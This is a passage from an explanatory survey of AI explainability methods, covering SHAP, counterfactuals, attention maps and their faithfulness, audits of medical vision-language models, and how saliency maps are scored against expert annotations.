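Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes an attribution to state the assumptions behind it. A lender would name the background data and the sampling method next to the values. "Compared with approved applicants, your debts added 8 points" is a claim another analyst can check. This disclosure addresses the dispute over absent features well, but it doesn't distinguish the two models that give the same +0.10, because their background data were identical.

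Defenders also recommend reporting interactions separately. The applicant refused over high debt and a late payment could then see that clearing her debts would help her more than her SHAP value for debt suggests. In the guarantor example, the interaction would show that the effect of the job depends on whether the applicant has a guarantor. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail on some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and makes a related argument for scoring groups of features.

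The last reply is to use a different tool for questions about what would change a decision. A *counterfactual explanation* gives an altered version of the applicant's data that would have led to the other decision, such as the same form with 10,000 more in savings. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) combines this with Shapley's method. It divides the difference in score between the refused applicant and an approved version of her among the features that changed. The method makes each change in small steps and averages over the orders of the steps.

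Moving features in smaller steps can change how they share credit for an interaction. Suppose two features a and b both move from 0 to 1 and their interaction adds a²b to the score. Ordinary Shapley values give each feature half of the 1 point. As the steps get smaller, a's share approaches 2/3 and b's approaches 1/3, because the score responds more strongly to a along the way. On a German credit dataset, accounting for this changed the ranking of features for 12.3% of applicants. Someone must still first choose an approved version of the application to compare against, and there are usually many suitable ones.

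Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, like SHAP values, are uninformative for arbitrary smooth functions. They also prove that counterfactuals become informative only if the model's output cannot change too fast. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, therefore want lenders to state how stable each counterfactual is. Without such a statement, an applicant might spend two years saving the amount the bank named and be refused again because she is two years older.

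## Whether attention follows what drives the prediction

Unlike SHAP values, an attention map can be computed without choosing replacement values for absent features. But it leaves out the value vectors, so it can highlight a token that adds almost nothing to the score.

Suppose a classifier scores a letter for "complaint" through a single attention layer. Token A, a full stop, has a weight of 0.9 and adds 0.1 to the score per unit of weight. Token B, the word "unacceptable", has a weight of 0.1 and adds 5 per unit. A contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.50. B accounts for 85% of the total, but the attention map highlights the full stop. Rollout has the same problem because it also uses only the weights. It gives A 0.45 and B 0.05.

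*Contribution Weights* (2026) gives a correction for real layers, where the values are vectors. If a token has weight α and value vector v, and the layer's output is o, the token's share in that output is

α × (length of v / length of o) × cos(angle between v and o)

The shares of all the tokens sum to 1. The cosine is 1 if v points the same way as o, 0 if the two are at right angles and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A token with a large weight can therefore add nothing to o or have a negative share. The shares describe only one layer's output, and later layers may use little of that output.

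### Attention on uninformative tokens

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measured attention weights and vector lengths separately in BERT, a transformer. The largest weights went to punctuation such as full stops, the classification token and the separator, which marks the end of a piece of text. These tokens contributed little because their vectors tended to be short where their weights were large. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69.

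A likely reason is that softmax forces each head's weights to sum to 1. When no token in a text is relevant to a head, the head must still assign its weight to some token, and a token with a short vector changes the head's output least. Researchers call a token that collects attention in this way a *sink*. Sinks can still affect the result indirectly. *Contribution Weights* reports that in a Llama language model, the sink suppresses the tokens that carry meaning and concentrates the contribution among them.

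A bank could leave punctuation out of its maps, but this would not help when A and B are both ordinary words. Averaging over heads causes a similar problem because it counts important and unimportant heads equally. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which researchers switched heads off one at a time. Heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads with lower average weights that responded to rare words were essential for unusual inputs.

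Tokens also mix across layers, a separate problem that rollout tries to solve. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes an alternative called attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the strongest routes from each word to the output. Like rollout, attention flow ignores the value vectors.

### Jain and Wallace's experiments

The main dispute over attention began with recurrent networks, an older kind of model that processes a text one word at a time and carries information along in a running vector. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that processed each text in both directions, so each word's vector could contain information from the whole text. One attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a final layer made the prediction.

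They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test the first claim, they compared the weights with the model's gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives average values, with a range where the two classes differed.

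| Texts | Gradients, recurrent network | Gradients, no mixing between words | Deletion, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Hospital discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Hospital discharge summaries, anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

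A value of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about two word pairs in three in the same order, compared with one in two by chance. Agreement was much better in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. This suggests that agreement was poor mainly because the recurrent network mixes information from different words.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. A very different set of weights highlighted "was" and gave the same 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

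For each text, they then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original weights while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence was close to 0.69.

Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify the condition almost with certainty, so the network must give them weight.

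They acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion gives a word's true importance. But the two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. If both were simply noisy, they should have disagreed with each other too.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but not the second. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from these parameters and searched for new ones separately for each text, which gave them much more freedom in choosing weights. They had not shown that any single model would produce all these alternative weights.

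Wiegreffe and Pinter also replied that attention can be *an* explanation without being *the* explanation; in their words, "existence does not entail exclusivity". They proposed four tests of their own.

In their first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each model with equal attention weights on all words. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the sports posts and the other news dataset because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

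Next, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. On short film-review sentences, the attention weights changed surprisingly little. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less unusual. This variation weakens Jain and Wallace's result, but it should worry a hospital, because two copies of the same system could give the same patient the same prediction and show the doctor different maps.

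The third test gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark important words, this model should predict better with them:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simpler model's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
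| A network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights beat both equal weights and the simpler model's own learned weights, so they are not arbitrary. However, the test is weak evidence of faithfulness because it measures whether the highlighted words help to predict the label. A map that highlighted "insulin" would do well even if the original network had relied on a shortcut such as the name of a ward.

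In the fourth test, shown in the last row of the table, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second complete network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. One model had to produce the alternative weights for every text, which answered their own objection to Jain and Wallace. On full film reviews, the second network predicted about as well as the original, with an F1 of 0.905 against 0.902, and its predictions differed by 0.022 on average. Its attention diverged from the original's by 0.615, close to the maximum, and its weights were poor guides for the simpler model.

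Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated, but that their own results should still make anyone looking for one true explanation cautious. The dispute is partly about what attention must show to count as an explanation. A second network with different attention weights doesn't prove that the first one's map is wrong, since the two may work differently. Shuffling the attention weights within one network is a stronger test, because if the prediction hardly changes, the original weights cannot explain why the network made it.

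### Serrano and Smith's erasure tests

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the weights at least rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings.

They first erased a single attention weight. In the models they report in most detail, the last attention layer combined sentences, usually ten or fewer. Erasing the highest sentence weight generally changed the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision. One reason is that several sentences may each be enough for the classification.

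They then erased items in order of attention weight until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared this ranking with one by gradient, which measures how fast the model's score for its chosen class rises as each weight increases. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences, the number of texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking did. The attention ranking usually needed fewer erasures than a random order.

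In some models that attended directly to words, a large fraction of the words had to be removed before the decision changed. A map that highlights five words in a complaint letter can therefore make the decision seem to rest on far fewer words than it did. The fraction that had to be removed was smaller when each word's vector drew only on its close neighbours, and much smaller when it drew on no other words. In that last case, attention generally did as well as gradients or better.

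Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. Their conclusion fits the evidence better than the other two papers' titles do.

### Why the weights sometimes hardly matter

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain how a network can ignore a complete reshuffling of its attention. In the networks that Jain and Wallace used, the final layer is a simple linear formula. If word t has weight αₜ and vector hₜ, the log-odds of the prediction are

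W × (sum of αₜhₜ) + b = sum of αₜ(W × hₜ + b)

The two sides are equal because the weights sum to 1. The bracket on the right is the log-odds the model would give if all the attention were on word t. If the brackets for three words are 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, every possible set of weights gives log-odds between 2.9 and 3.1, or a probability of about 0.95. The recurrent network has already encoded the prediction in every word's hidden state, so it makes little difference which words get the most attention.

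On business and world news, putting all the attention on one word gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89. When Tutek and Šnajder penalised the network during training for moving a word's vector far from its original value, the average fell to 0.62, so the prediction depended more on the attention weights.

The same change made a large difference on film reviews. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones, without retraining, cut the ordinary network's F1 by 10 percentage points and the penalised network's by 56. With its learned weights, the penalised network scored 87.1%, only slightly below the ordinary network's 88.3%. This is one of the best results for supporters of attention, because it shows that developers can make predictions depend on the weights with little loss of accuracy.

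Tutek and Šnajder's work doesn't show that the attention weights fall on the right words. They define a faithful map as one that highlights the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. They also warn that their method is not foolproof, and cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to keep attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy. A lender could use that technique to keep a sensitive word off the map while its model still relied on the word.

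### From recurrent networks to transformers

The 2019 numbers do not apply directly to transformers, because both critical papers studied a single attention layer on top of another network. Serrano and Smith say that attention with several heads may behave differently.

The main cause they identified, mixing between words, does carry over to transformers, which mix words in every layer. In a small additional experiment, Tutek and Šnajder stacked more recurrent layers and found that the attention weights mattered less. On film reviews, the loss from switching to equal weights shrank from 10 points with one layer to 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three.

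But transformers also have features that help each token's vector keep information about its own word. Residual connections carry the token's old vector forward, and BERT's first stage of training includes guessing hidden words from their context. Tutek and Šnajder tested both ideas in recurrent networks and found that the vectors kept more of this information.

The direct evidence on transformers is mixed. Rollout did well on Abnar and Zuidema's small model and badly on their larger one. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues that researchers cannot meaningfully alter attention weights in isolation, and that the weights affect the output indirectly but still give complementary insight. One of its methods calculates Shapley values from attention instead of predictions.

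*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports a more favourable result for text, using BERT classifiers. For each token, the method takes 24 attention weights from the last layer. Each of the 12 heads provides two, one from the classification token to that token and one in the other direction. A small neural network then learns to turn these weights into a score for whether a person would mark the token as important.

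Mihaila trained the network on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. The network's F1 for agreement with human marks was 0.473 on hate speech, against 0.396 for the best of 13 other methods, and 0.398 on film-review sentences, against 0.350. Simply averaging attention across heads therefore loses information about which words are important.

But the network learned to highlight the words people mark, which may differ from the words BERT uses. Mihaila argues that plausibility is a more principled measure for high-stakes applications, because deleting words creates unnatural text and leaves no ground truth. Deletion tests do have these weaknesses, but a plausible map can still be unfaithful. If the bank's complaint classifier relied on a reference number in the letterhead, a network that had learned well from human marks would still highlight "unacceptable", which would hide the shortcut.

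Developers still use attention displays despite the unresolved dispute. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) says these displays remain relevant for medical document classifiers, but also cites research that gives more importance to the small networks between attention layers.

### Medical models that answer questions about images

Recent work on attention has moved to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and produce an answer. A doctor might give one a chest X-ray and ask whether the heart is enlarged. An attention map then shows the attention weights from the last word of the question to each patch of the image.

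Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, used such maps to study eight medical models. They worked with three clinicians to write roughly 28,000 questions on images in which experts had marked the relevant region. For each map, they divided the attention inside the marked box by the average for a box of that size. Attention matched the marked regions less well on medical images than on everyday photographs. They also cite earlier work in which attention reliably fell on the correct region in photographs.

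Liu and colleagues conclude that medical models often fail to use the relevant part of the image. This conclusion assumes that attention shows what a model uses. They chose attention partly because gradients and occlusion require much more computation at the scale of their study. When they suppressed attention to regions they judged irrelevant, the models' results improved on six benchmarks with more than 110,000 questions. The attention weights therefore affect the answers, but this doesn't mean that an attention map ranks regions by their effect.

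*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) directly tested whether attention follows what drives the prediction in five models. Three were versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, one original and two fine-tuned. The others were Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, and LLaVA-RAD, which was built for radiology. The controls were two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, with Grad-CAM maps instead of attention.

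#### Overlap with what radiologists marked

The first test used 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan took the 10% of image patches that received the most attention and measured their overlap with the boxes, then repeated this with boxes in the wrong place. For the original MedGemma, the overlap was 0.037 with the true boxes, 0.042 with shifted boxes, 0.048 with boxes of random size and 0.052 with boxes placed far away. Its attention therefore overlapped less with the findings than with arbitrary parts of the image. The pattern was the same when they used other layers.

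The second test used exact outlines of findings on 643 X-rays from CheXlocalize, a public benchmark. The largest share of a language model's map to fall inside the outline was 21.4%, for plain attention in a fine-tuned MedGemma. Rollout's share was 7.3%, which was no better than chance.

Sadanandan and Behzadan say that the classifiers passed this test, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. A pass would show that the fault lies in the language models' maps and not in the measure. The DenseNet classifier placed 0.209 of its map inside the outline, about the same as the best language model. The brightest point of its map fell inside the outline on 37.5% of images, against 42.9% for plain attention in a fine-tuned MedGemma.

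They rely instead on how far each map outperforms a shuffled version, and describe the classifiers' margins as larger than the language models'. But this test does not separate the two groups well. On the brightest-point measure, the DenseNet's margin was 12.5 percentage points, while one version of MedGemma reached 17.1 with gradient-weighted attention. The classifiers' results were statistically significant on every measure, but so were some of the language models'.

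Both tests also compare maps with radiologists' marks, so they measure plausibility.

#### Hiding patches of the image

The third test measures faithfulness. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into 256 patches, hid them one at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the resulting map of each patch's effect with the attention map by rank correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that attention ranked the patches in the same order as their effect, and 0 would mean that the two rankings had no relationship. The table also gives the shares of attention and of measured effect that fell inside the radiologist's box.

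| Model | Correlation | Attention in the box | Effect in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Four of the five correlations are negative, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, but they are small. In practice, the map gives almost no information about which patches matter. A correlation of −0.098 is too weak for doctors to find the important patches by looking where attention is lowest. The results were negative whichever colour the researchers used to hide the patches.

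Qwen3-VL's attention could mislead a radiologist. About a fifth of it fell inside the box, more than for any other model in the table, but hiding those patches accounted for only 3% of the measured effect. In MedGemma, by contrast, the marked region mattered more to the answers than the model's attention suggested.

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but this does not show that its attention follows what drives the prediction. A rank correlation ignores the size of effects, so attention can match the ranking of patches even when none of them matters much. LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases, so a doctor would see a heatmap over an image that rarely affected the answer. Hiding a patch therefore barely changed the output, and only 0.5% of the measured effect fell inside the box.

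Other methods did no better. When the researchers ignored whether hiding a patch raised or lowered the model's preference, the original MedGemma's correlation was −0.263 for plain attention, −0.257 for rollout and −0.276 for integrated gradients. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, scored close to zero.

Sadanandan and Behzadan say that the classifiers passed all three tests, but they report no patch-test correlations for either one. This missing control is important because if the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map also had a correlation near zero, the likely fault would be in the test, since a good classifier can fill in a small hidden patch. They also report an insertion test, in which the DenseNet's map beat a random one by 0.024. The language models' differences were no larger than 0.024 in either direction, so this is weak evidence that the DenseNet differs from them.

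They repeated the comparison for MedGemma on 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, another collection with boxes drawn by radiologists. The correlations were slightly positive, at 0.061 for the original model and 0.061 and 0.053 for the fine-tuned versions. Attention inside the true box exceeded a shuffled control in only about three cases in ten. The change of sign suggests that attention in these models has no stable relationship with importance and that the earlier negative correlations do not hold generally.

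CheXagent, a model specialised for chest X-rays, does not provide the attention weights this test needs, so the researchers hid the region the radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. There was no clear difference on the first collection, but a large one on VinDr-CXR. A model can therefore use the right region on some data but not on other data, so a hospital would need to test this on its own images.

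#### Regions known to matter

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, dealt with the main weakness of comparing maps with experts' boxes. They included an X-ray only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor changed the rest of the image. In these X-rays, the expert's box contained something the model needed.

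The study applied 11 methods to six open models. The table shows how much of each method's highlighted area lay inside the verified boxes for three collections of X-rays.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 48% | 11% | 31% |
| Rollout | 13% | 2% | 9% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| Hiding parts of the image | 60% | 22% | 44% |

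Gradient-weighted attention covered 99.9% to 100% of the boxes because its own maps, once the researchers had turned them into boxes, highlighted almost the entire image. Its respectable-looking figures therefore reflect how much of each image the findings occupy, and are roughly what a random guess would score.

Plain attention did somewhat better than that on all three collections, so it contained some information about what the models used. Rollout did far worse, although it had beaten plain attention in Abnar and Zuidema's test on sentences. Hiding parts of the image did better than any attention method, but it required running the model many more times.

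These results concern models that write answers. In Wollek and colleagues' deletion test on a vision transformer trained only to classify X-rays, gradient-weighted attention clearly outperformed Grad-CAM. A hospital with such a classifier has better grounds for using attention maps than one with a question-answering model, but it cannot assume a method that worked on one network will work on another.

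## What agreement with human experts shows

Several of the tests on medical models compared maps with regions that radiologists had marked. Banks and hospitals can easily run this kind of check, because it needs only some explanations and a few experts to mark the same cases. If the explanations match the experts' marks, it is natural to conclude that the model uses the information a competent person would use.

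A match can have other causes, though. The explanation may highlight what people expect regardless of what the model does, as in the example of the nurse's debts. Or the model may rely on a shortcut that lies inside the marked region. A mismatch is ambiguous too, because the model may be faulty, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the experts may have left out valid evidence.

### Measures of agreement

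Suppose a complaints officer marks four words in a 20-word letter. An explanation also highlights four words, and two of them are the officer's. Precision, the share of highlighted words that the officer marked, is 2/4. Recall, the share of the officer's words that the explanation found, is also 2/4. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50

*Intersection over union* (IoU), or Jaccard similarity, is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that either one chose. Here that is 2 out of 6, or 0.33. For a single case, IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so one vendor could report an F1 of 0.50 and another an IoU of 0.33 for the same result.

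Two people rarely mark exactly the same boundaries for a phrase. ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues' collection of human-marked text datasets, therefore includes a looser score. It counts a highlighted phrase as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a marked phrase is at least 0.5.

The same formulas apply to image pixels once someone has chosen how bright a pixel must be to count as highlighted. The *pointing game* avoids this choice by counting a map as correct if its brightest point lies inside the expert's region. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *CAMAL* that this ignores the rest of the map. A map could have its brightest point on a tumour and nearly all its remaining brightness on the hospital's label, and still count as correct.

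Rank correlation compares the two full rankings, so it needs no cut-off. If an expert ranks four words 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the explanation swaps the first two, the squared differences in rank add up to 2. Spearman's correlation is then 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.80. Few experts would rank every word of a letter or every patch of a scan, but eye-tracking can supply a ranking by recording how long an expert looks at each part.

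Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, analysed the gaze of five radiologists who read the same 41 chest X-rays. They divided each image into 16 squares and added up the viewing time in each. The radiologists consistently spent the most time on the four central squares, which cover the lungs and heart. This is good evidence that radiologists inspect X-rays in similar ways, but it also makes gaze a lenient standard for judging a map. Any map that is bright in the middle will correlate with gaze, whatever is wrong with the patient. A fairer test would also measure how much of the correlation remains when the map is compared with gaze recorded on another patient's X-ray.

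Where radiologists look also differs from what they base a diagnosis on. They work through a checklist that runs from the airways to foreign objects such as tubes, so they spend time on healthy areas to rule problems out. A map that matched their gaze perfectly would highlight many areas that had no influence on the diagnosis.

The simplest measure is to ask experts whether an explanation looks right, but their answers depend on more than the explanation. In Wollek and colleagues' study, radiologists usually rejected even maps drawn exactly over the collapsed lung if the model had missed the condition.

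### Chance and a second expert

An F1 of 0.50 means little without two other figures. One is the score that chance would give. Four words picked at random from the 20-word letter would include 0.8 of the officer's words on average, for an F1 of 0.20. In an eight-word message, four random words would average 0.50. For images, researchers can move the expert's box to the wrong place and score the map again. The audit of medical vision-language models did this, and one model's attention overlapped more with the misplaced boxes than with the true ones.

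The other figure is how well experts agree with each other. If a second officer marks four words and shares three with the first, their F1 is 0.75, and an explanation can hardly be expected to do better. The explanation's position between the two yardsticks is

(score − chance) / (agreement between experts − chance) = (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.55

so it covers a little over half the distance from random picks to a second officer. Agreement between people can be low. The two annotation companies in Kenny and Shah's insurance study agreed on only 61% of concepts, so no explanation could have matched both companies well.

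*CheXlocalize* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of findings on chest X-rays, and scored other radiologists against the same outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. The study tested convolutional networks, so its scores are weak evidence about current transformers. Its design is still a good model for a hospital, because an overlap of 0.3 is much closer to human performance if radiologists reach 0.4 than if they reach 0.8.

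Agreement scores also depend on how researchers combine several people's marks. In *SIDU-TXT*, Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2024) asked four people to pick up to ten words each from 50 film reviews, and pooled every word that anyone picked. Such a pool is easier to match than the words most people agree on. Their word-level measure also considered only words that people had picked, so highlighting irrelevant words as well did not lower a method's score.

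The SIDU-TXT study's sentence-level scores penalise irrelevant highlights. SIDU-TXT, its own method for convolutional networks, reached an F1 of 0.50, against 0.38 for Grad-CAM and 0.29 for LIME. In a deletion test on 100 reviews, the areas under the curve were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.24 respectively, where lower is better. SIDU-TXT was thus both the most plausible and the most faithful method in this study. On five of ERASER's seven datasets, however, the two measures favoured different methods, so a bank cannot infer faithfulness from agreement with humans, or agreement from faithfulness.

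### Emergency notes with planted signs

Film reviews leave some doubt about which words a model ought to use. Delaunay (2026) removed this doubt in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* by generating the texts. The paper audits language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing a reply. Companies released several of these models in September and October 2026, and one proposed use is *triage*, sorting emergency patients by urgency.

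A program wrote 300 triage notes, 100 for each of three urgency levels. Each note describes the patient, adds one or two sentences with clinical signs such as dangerously low blood pressure, and ends with neutral details such as the patient's job. A third of the notes also contain an alarming but irrelevant sentence, for example about a worried family. The program marked where it had put the clinical signs. These marks follow published triage criteria, but no clinician made them.

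If the sentences containing the signs in a note totalled twelve words, Delaunay counted how many of the explanation's twelve top-ranked words were in those sentences. Across four methods and two forms of question, the share was 48% to 56%, against about 33% for a random ranking. The table gives results for the smallest model on the three-level question. It also includes results for pairs of sentences in which human annotators had marked the words that decide whether one sentence follows from the other. "Deleting one word" scores each word by how far the prediction falls without it.

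| Method | Top words in clinical signs | Top words marked by people | Area under deletion curve, triage notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 55.1% | 59.1% | 0.197 |
| LIME | 50.0% | 57.5% | 0.152 |
| KernelSHAP | 48.3% | 56.5% | 0.122 |
| Random ranking | 32.5% | 21.6% | 0.561 |

After correction for chance, KernelSHAP's agreement score covered 23% of the distance from random to perfect on the triage notes and 45% on the sentence pairs, although the uncorrected scores look similar. A perfect score on the notes would be a strange goal because the marks cover whole sentences, such as "The patient has been seizing continuously for over five minutes". To score 100%, an explanation would have to rank "the" and "has" above every word outside the marked sentences.

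More importantly, the methods rank in opposite orders on agreement and faithfulness. Deleting one word agreed best with the planted signs but did worst of the three in the deletion test. A hospital that chose its method by agreement would therefore choose the least faithful one. Deleting one word probably did worst because many notes contain two signs, each enough for the rating, and the method underrates both, as it did with the two copies of "unacceptable".

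Delaunay confirmed this weakness without expert opinion, using rules whose effect was known. The instructions told a model to rate a routine note as needing immediate care if it contained either of two code words, and the note contained both. In runs where the model followed the rule, the two code words should have ranked highest. Deleting one word at a time put code words in only 71% of the top two places, compared with 100% for KernelSHAP.

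One note shows why a mismatch may be worth investigating. A woman "presents to the emergency department" with a continuous seizure and very low blood pressure. KernelSHAP gave "seizing" the highest value, 0.27, and "emergency" the second highest, 0.22. A triage nurse would not mark "emergency", because here it only refers to where the patient is. If the model does rely on that word, the low agreement reveals a fault in the model rather than in KernelSHAP.

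Agreement was also a poor guide to whether the model was right. The agreement scores in the table cover only correct predictions. When Delaunay included incorrect ones, the share for KernelSHAP and a close variant rose from 48–49% to 49–50%, so explanations of wrong predictions must have matched the signs at least as well. The smallest model rated only 64% of the notes correctly, and its mistakes came from rating urgent patients as needing immediate care. It could highlight the right evidence and still give the wrong rating, so a nurse who approved the highlighted words would have had no warning of the error.

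A smaller comparison, which used 12 triage notes per model and again counted only correct predictions, supports the same conclusion. The top words fell inside the signs 48.7% of the time for the smallest model and 48.4% for Clef-Flash-9B, which rated 97% of all the notes correctly. Two other accurate models scored 54% and 57%. With so few notes, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they give a hospital no reason to use agreement instead of measuring accuracy.

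### Asylum files and legal experts

Template notes are much simpler than the cases in which public bodies have to justify their decisions. Jahromi and colleagues also applied their three methods to a network trained on 14,987 Danish asylum files from 1995 to 2021 to predict whether the Refugee Appeals Board granted or rejected each claim.

Three researchers with academic and practical experience of asylum law judged heatmaps for three case files of about 5,000 words each. They saw the heatmaps in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They assessed whether each heatmap explained the prediction well and highlighted legally relevant text, such as passages on the grounds for the claim and the credibility of the evidence.

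SIDU-TXT highlighted the asylum claim, travel routes, motives and characteristics such as citizenship, religion and ethnicity, but sometimes missed documents about the applicant's experiences. Grad-CAM covered more of the evidence, including medical assessments and the order of events, but it also highlighted many words such as "the" and "of". LIME mainly highlighted such words. The experts trusted SIDU-TXT and Grad-CAM to varying degrees, and Jahromi and colleagues conclude that neither method fully met the experts' expectations.

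The study helps show what lawyers look for, but it covers only three files and has no numerical score, so it cannot rank the methods reliably. It also shows that a network can highlight legally relevant words without using them properly. Religion and ethnicity belong in an asylum decision because people flee persecution on those grounds. But a network would highlight the same words if it had merely learned the shortcut that the Board rejects most applicants of a certain nationality. The heatmap shows which parts of the file the network relies on, but not whether it treats them as grounds for persecution or as a shortcut.

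An expert could also approve of the highlighted passages without learning how well the network predicts outcomes, and it may have been barely more accurate than a program that rejected everyone. Rejections made up 83% of the files and grants 15%, while 2% went back for another decision, so such a program would be right in about 85% of the granted and rejected cases. The network's overall recall was 85.2%, which is the same as its share of correct predictions if recall was averaged in one common way. The training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, so the network may still have been better at finding grants.

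### How a mismatch exposes a shortcut

The best argument for comparing explanations with expert opinion comes from cases where they disagree. The chest X-ray network that Rudin describes relied on the word "portable" printed on the images. Wollek and colleagues' radiologists noticed that some maps highlighted chest tubes instead of the collapsed lung. Experts can recognise these problems without knowing anything about neural networks, because they know that a printed word doesn't show the condition of a lung and that doctors insert chest tubes after diagnosing a collapsed lung.

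This check can find faults that an accuracy figure misses, because an expert can object to the network relying on the word "portable" even when doing so raises the test score. The check also takes little work, because a few dozen maps may be enough to reveal a shortcut that the network uses often.

A highlight that looks odd to experts doesn't prove that the network relied on something irrelevant. In Petsiuk and colleagues' example, the road was useful evidence for a car, although nobody would have marked it. The developers can test whether the network used the word "portable" by covering it and running the network again. If the prediction changes, the network used the word, and the radiologists can then decide whether it should have.

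This approach is limited because experts notice only what looks odd to them. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on known shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal those shortcuts to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested, including feature attributions, were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model used a shortcut when it did not.

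A map can highlight the word "portable" because it appears in one spot on the image, but other shortcuts are spread across the whole image. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients and its old machine produces slightly grainier X-rays. A network could learn that grain predicts disease. Because the grain also covers the lungs, a perfectly faithful map might highlight them. The radiologist would approve of the map, but the network would fail when the hospital replaced its machine.

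Similarly, a text classifier for complaints might respond to the word "unacceptable" because it appears in one branch's standard form for recording complaints. An expert would see the highlighted word as a good reason for the classification, although the classifier had learned to recognise the form.

### Training a model to agree

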